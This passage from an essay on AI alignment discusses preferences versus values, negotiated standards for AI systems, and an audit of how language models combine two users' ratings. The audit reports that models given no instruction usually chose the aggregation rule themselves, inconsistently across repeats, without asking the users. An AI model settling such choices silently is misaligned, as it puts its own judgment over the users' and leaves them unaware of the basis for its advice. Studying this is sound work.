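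Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the problem starts before anyone chooses a rule for combining preferences. People form preferences from their values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which builds on their critique, reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that most use preferences as a stand-in for values without defining values.

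In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The answers are good evidence about what users would enjoy, but poor evidence about whether the chatbot should generate those stories. A better way of combining the answers wouldn't help, because the developers asked the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto. More generally, they want the people affected to negotiate standards for each role an AI system plays. The team could agree, for instance, that whoever orders lunch must choose something everyone can eat.

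One reply is that negotiation still requires aggregation. Halpern and colleagues note that a written list of principles for an AI system itself comes from combining people's views, and that someone still has to decide what to do when the principles conflict. If the team can't agree on a standard for lunch, it needs a rule for settling that disagreement.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can agree on a few standards more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's benefits. This is plausible for the lunch, where one standard replaces a weekly argument about points. Where no real agreement exists, they suggest using the standards people would agree to. Research on imagined bargaining could help predict those standards, though people with a stake tend to imagine agreements that favor themselves.

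Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that negotiation between people with bad values may endorse those values. They want AI systems to be competent, within limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that nobody can negotiate away. These limits would stop a system from helping the manager falsify the lunch budget, but both dishes are legal, so the limits wouldn't settle which to order. They also defend the limits as what people want from AI when they reflect on it, so their argument still depends on people's considered judgements, even though they reject combined preferences as a target.

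### Who picks the rule?

People now ask chatbots to settle such disagreements. In an August audit, *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three language models two users' ratings of five options and asked for a joint recommendation. In 1,200 of the cases, half with random ratings and half with real film ratings, the utilitarian sum and maximin picked different options. The prompt either didn't specify who should choose the rule, kept the choice for the users, or left it to the model.

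| Recommended a single option | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt doesn't say who chooses the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Users keep the choice | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Model may choose | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the decision stayed with the users, the models almost always explained which option would come out best under each approach and asked which approach to use. The prompt had told them to consult the user if reasonable approaches disagreed, so this mainly shows that they can recognize when that instruction applies and follow it. When both users had the same favorite, the models still recommended it in 83% to 100% of cases, so they had not simply stopped giving advice.

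The results without instructions matter more, because most people wouldn't think to say who should choose the rule. In that case, the models usually chose it themselves. They applied either rule correctly in all 1,500 cases when told which to use, but their choices varied when they were left to decide. With random ratings and permission to choose, GPT and Qwen picked the option with the largest total about 80% of the time, and Claude did so 53% of the time. Repeating a prompt changed the chosen option in 8% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Users therefore can't safely assume that a model follows one fixed rule.

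In one of Du's cases, the options that matter are C and D.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Your rating | 1 | 4 |
| The other person's rating | 9 | 4 |
| Total | **10** | 8 |
| Lower rating | 1 | **4** |

When they were free to choose, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. A planner with an inequality aversion above one half would choose D. The health experiments suggest that most people are that averse to inequality, if they treat ratings as they treat savings. A developer could use that finding to set a default, and should tell users what the default is.

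Asking the user which rule to apply can also favor the user. If only you are typing, you can ask for the option with the highest lower rating and get D, while the other person would have argued for the highest total and got C. To avoid this, two people could agree on a rule before they rate the options, when neither can tell whom it will favor.
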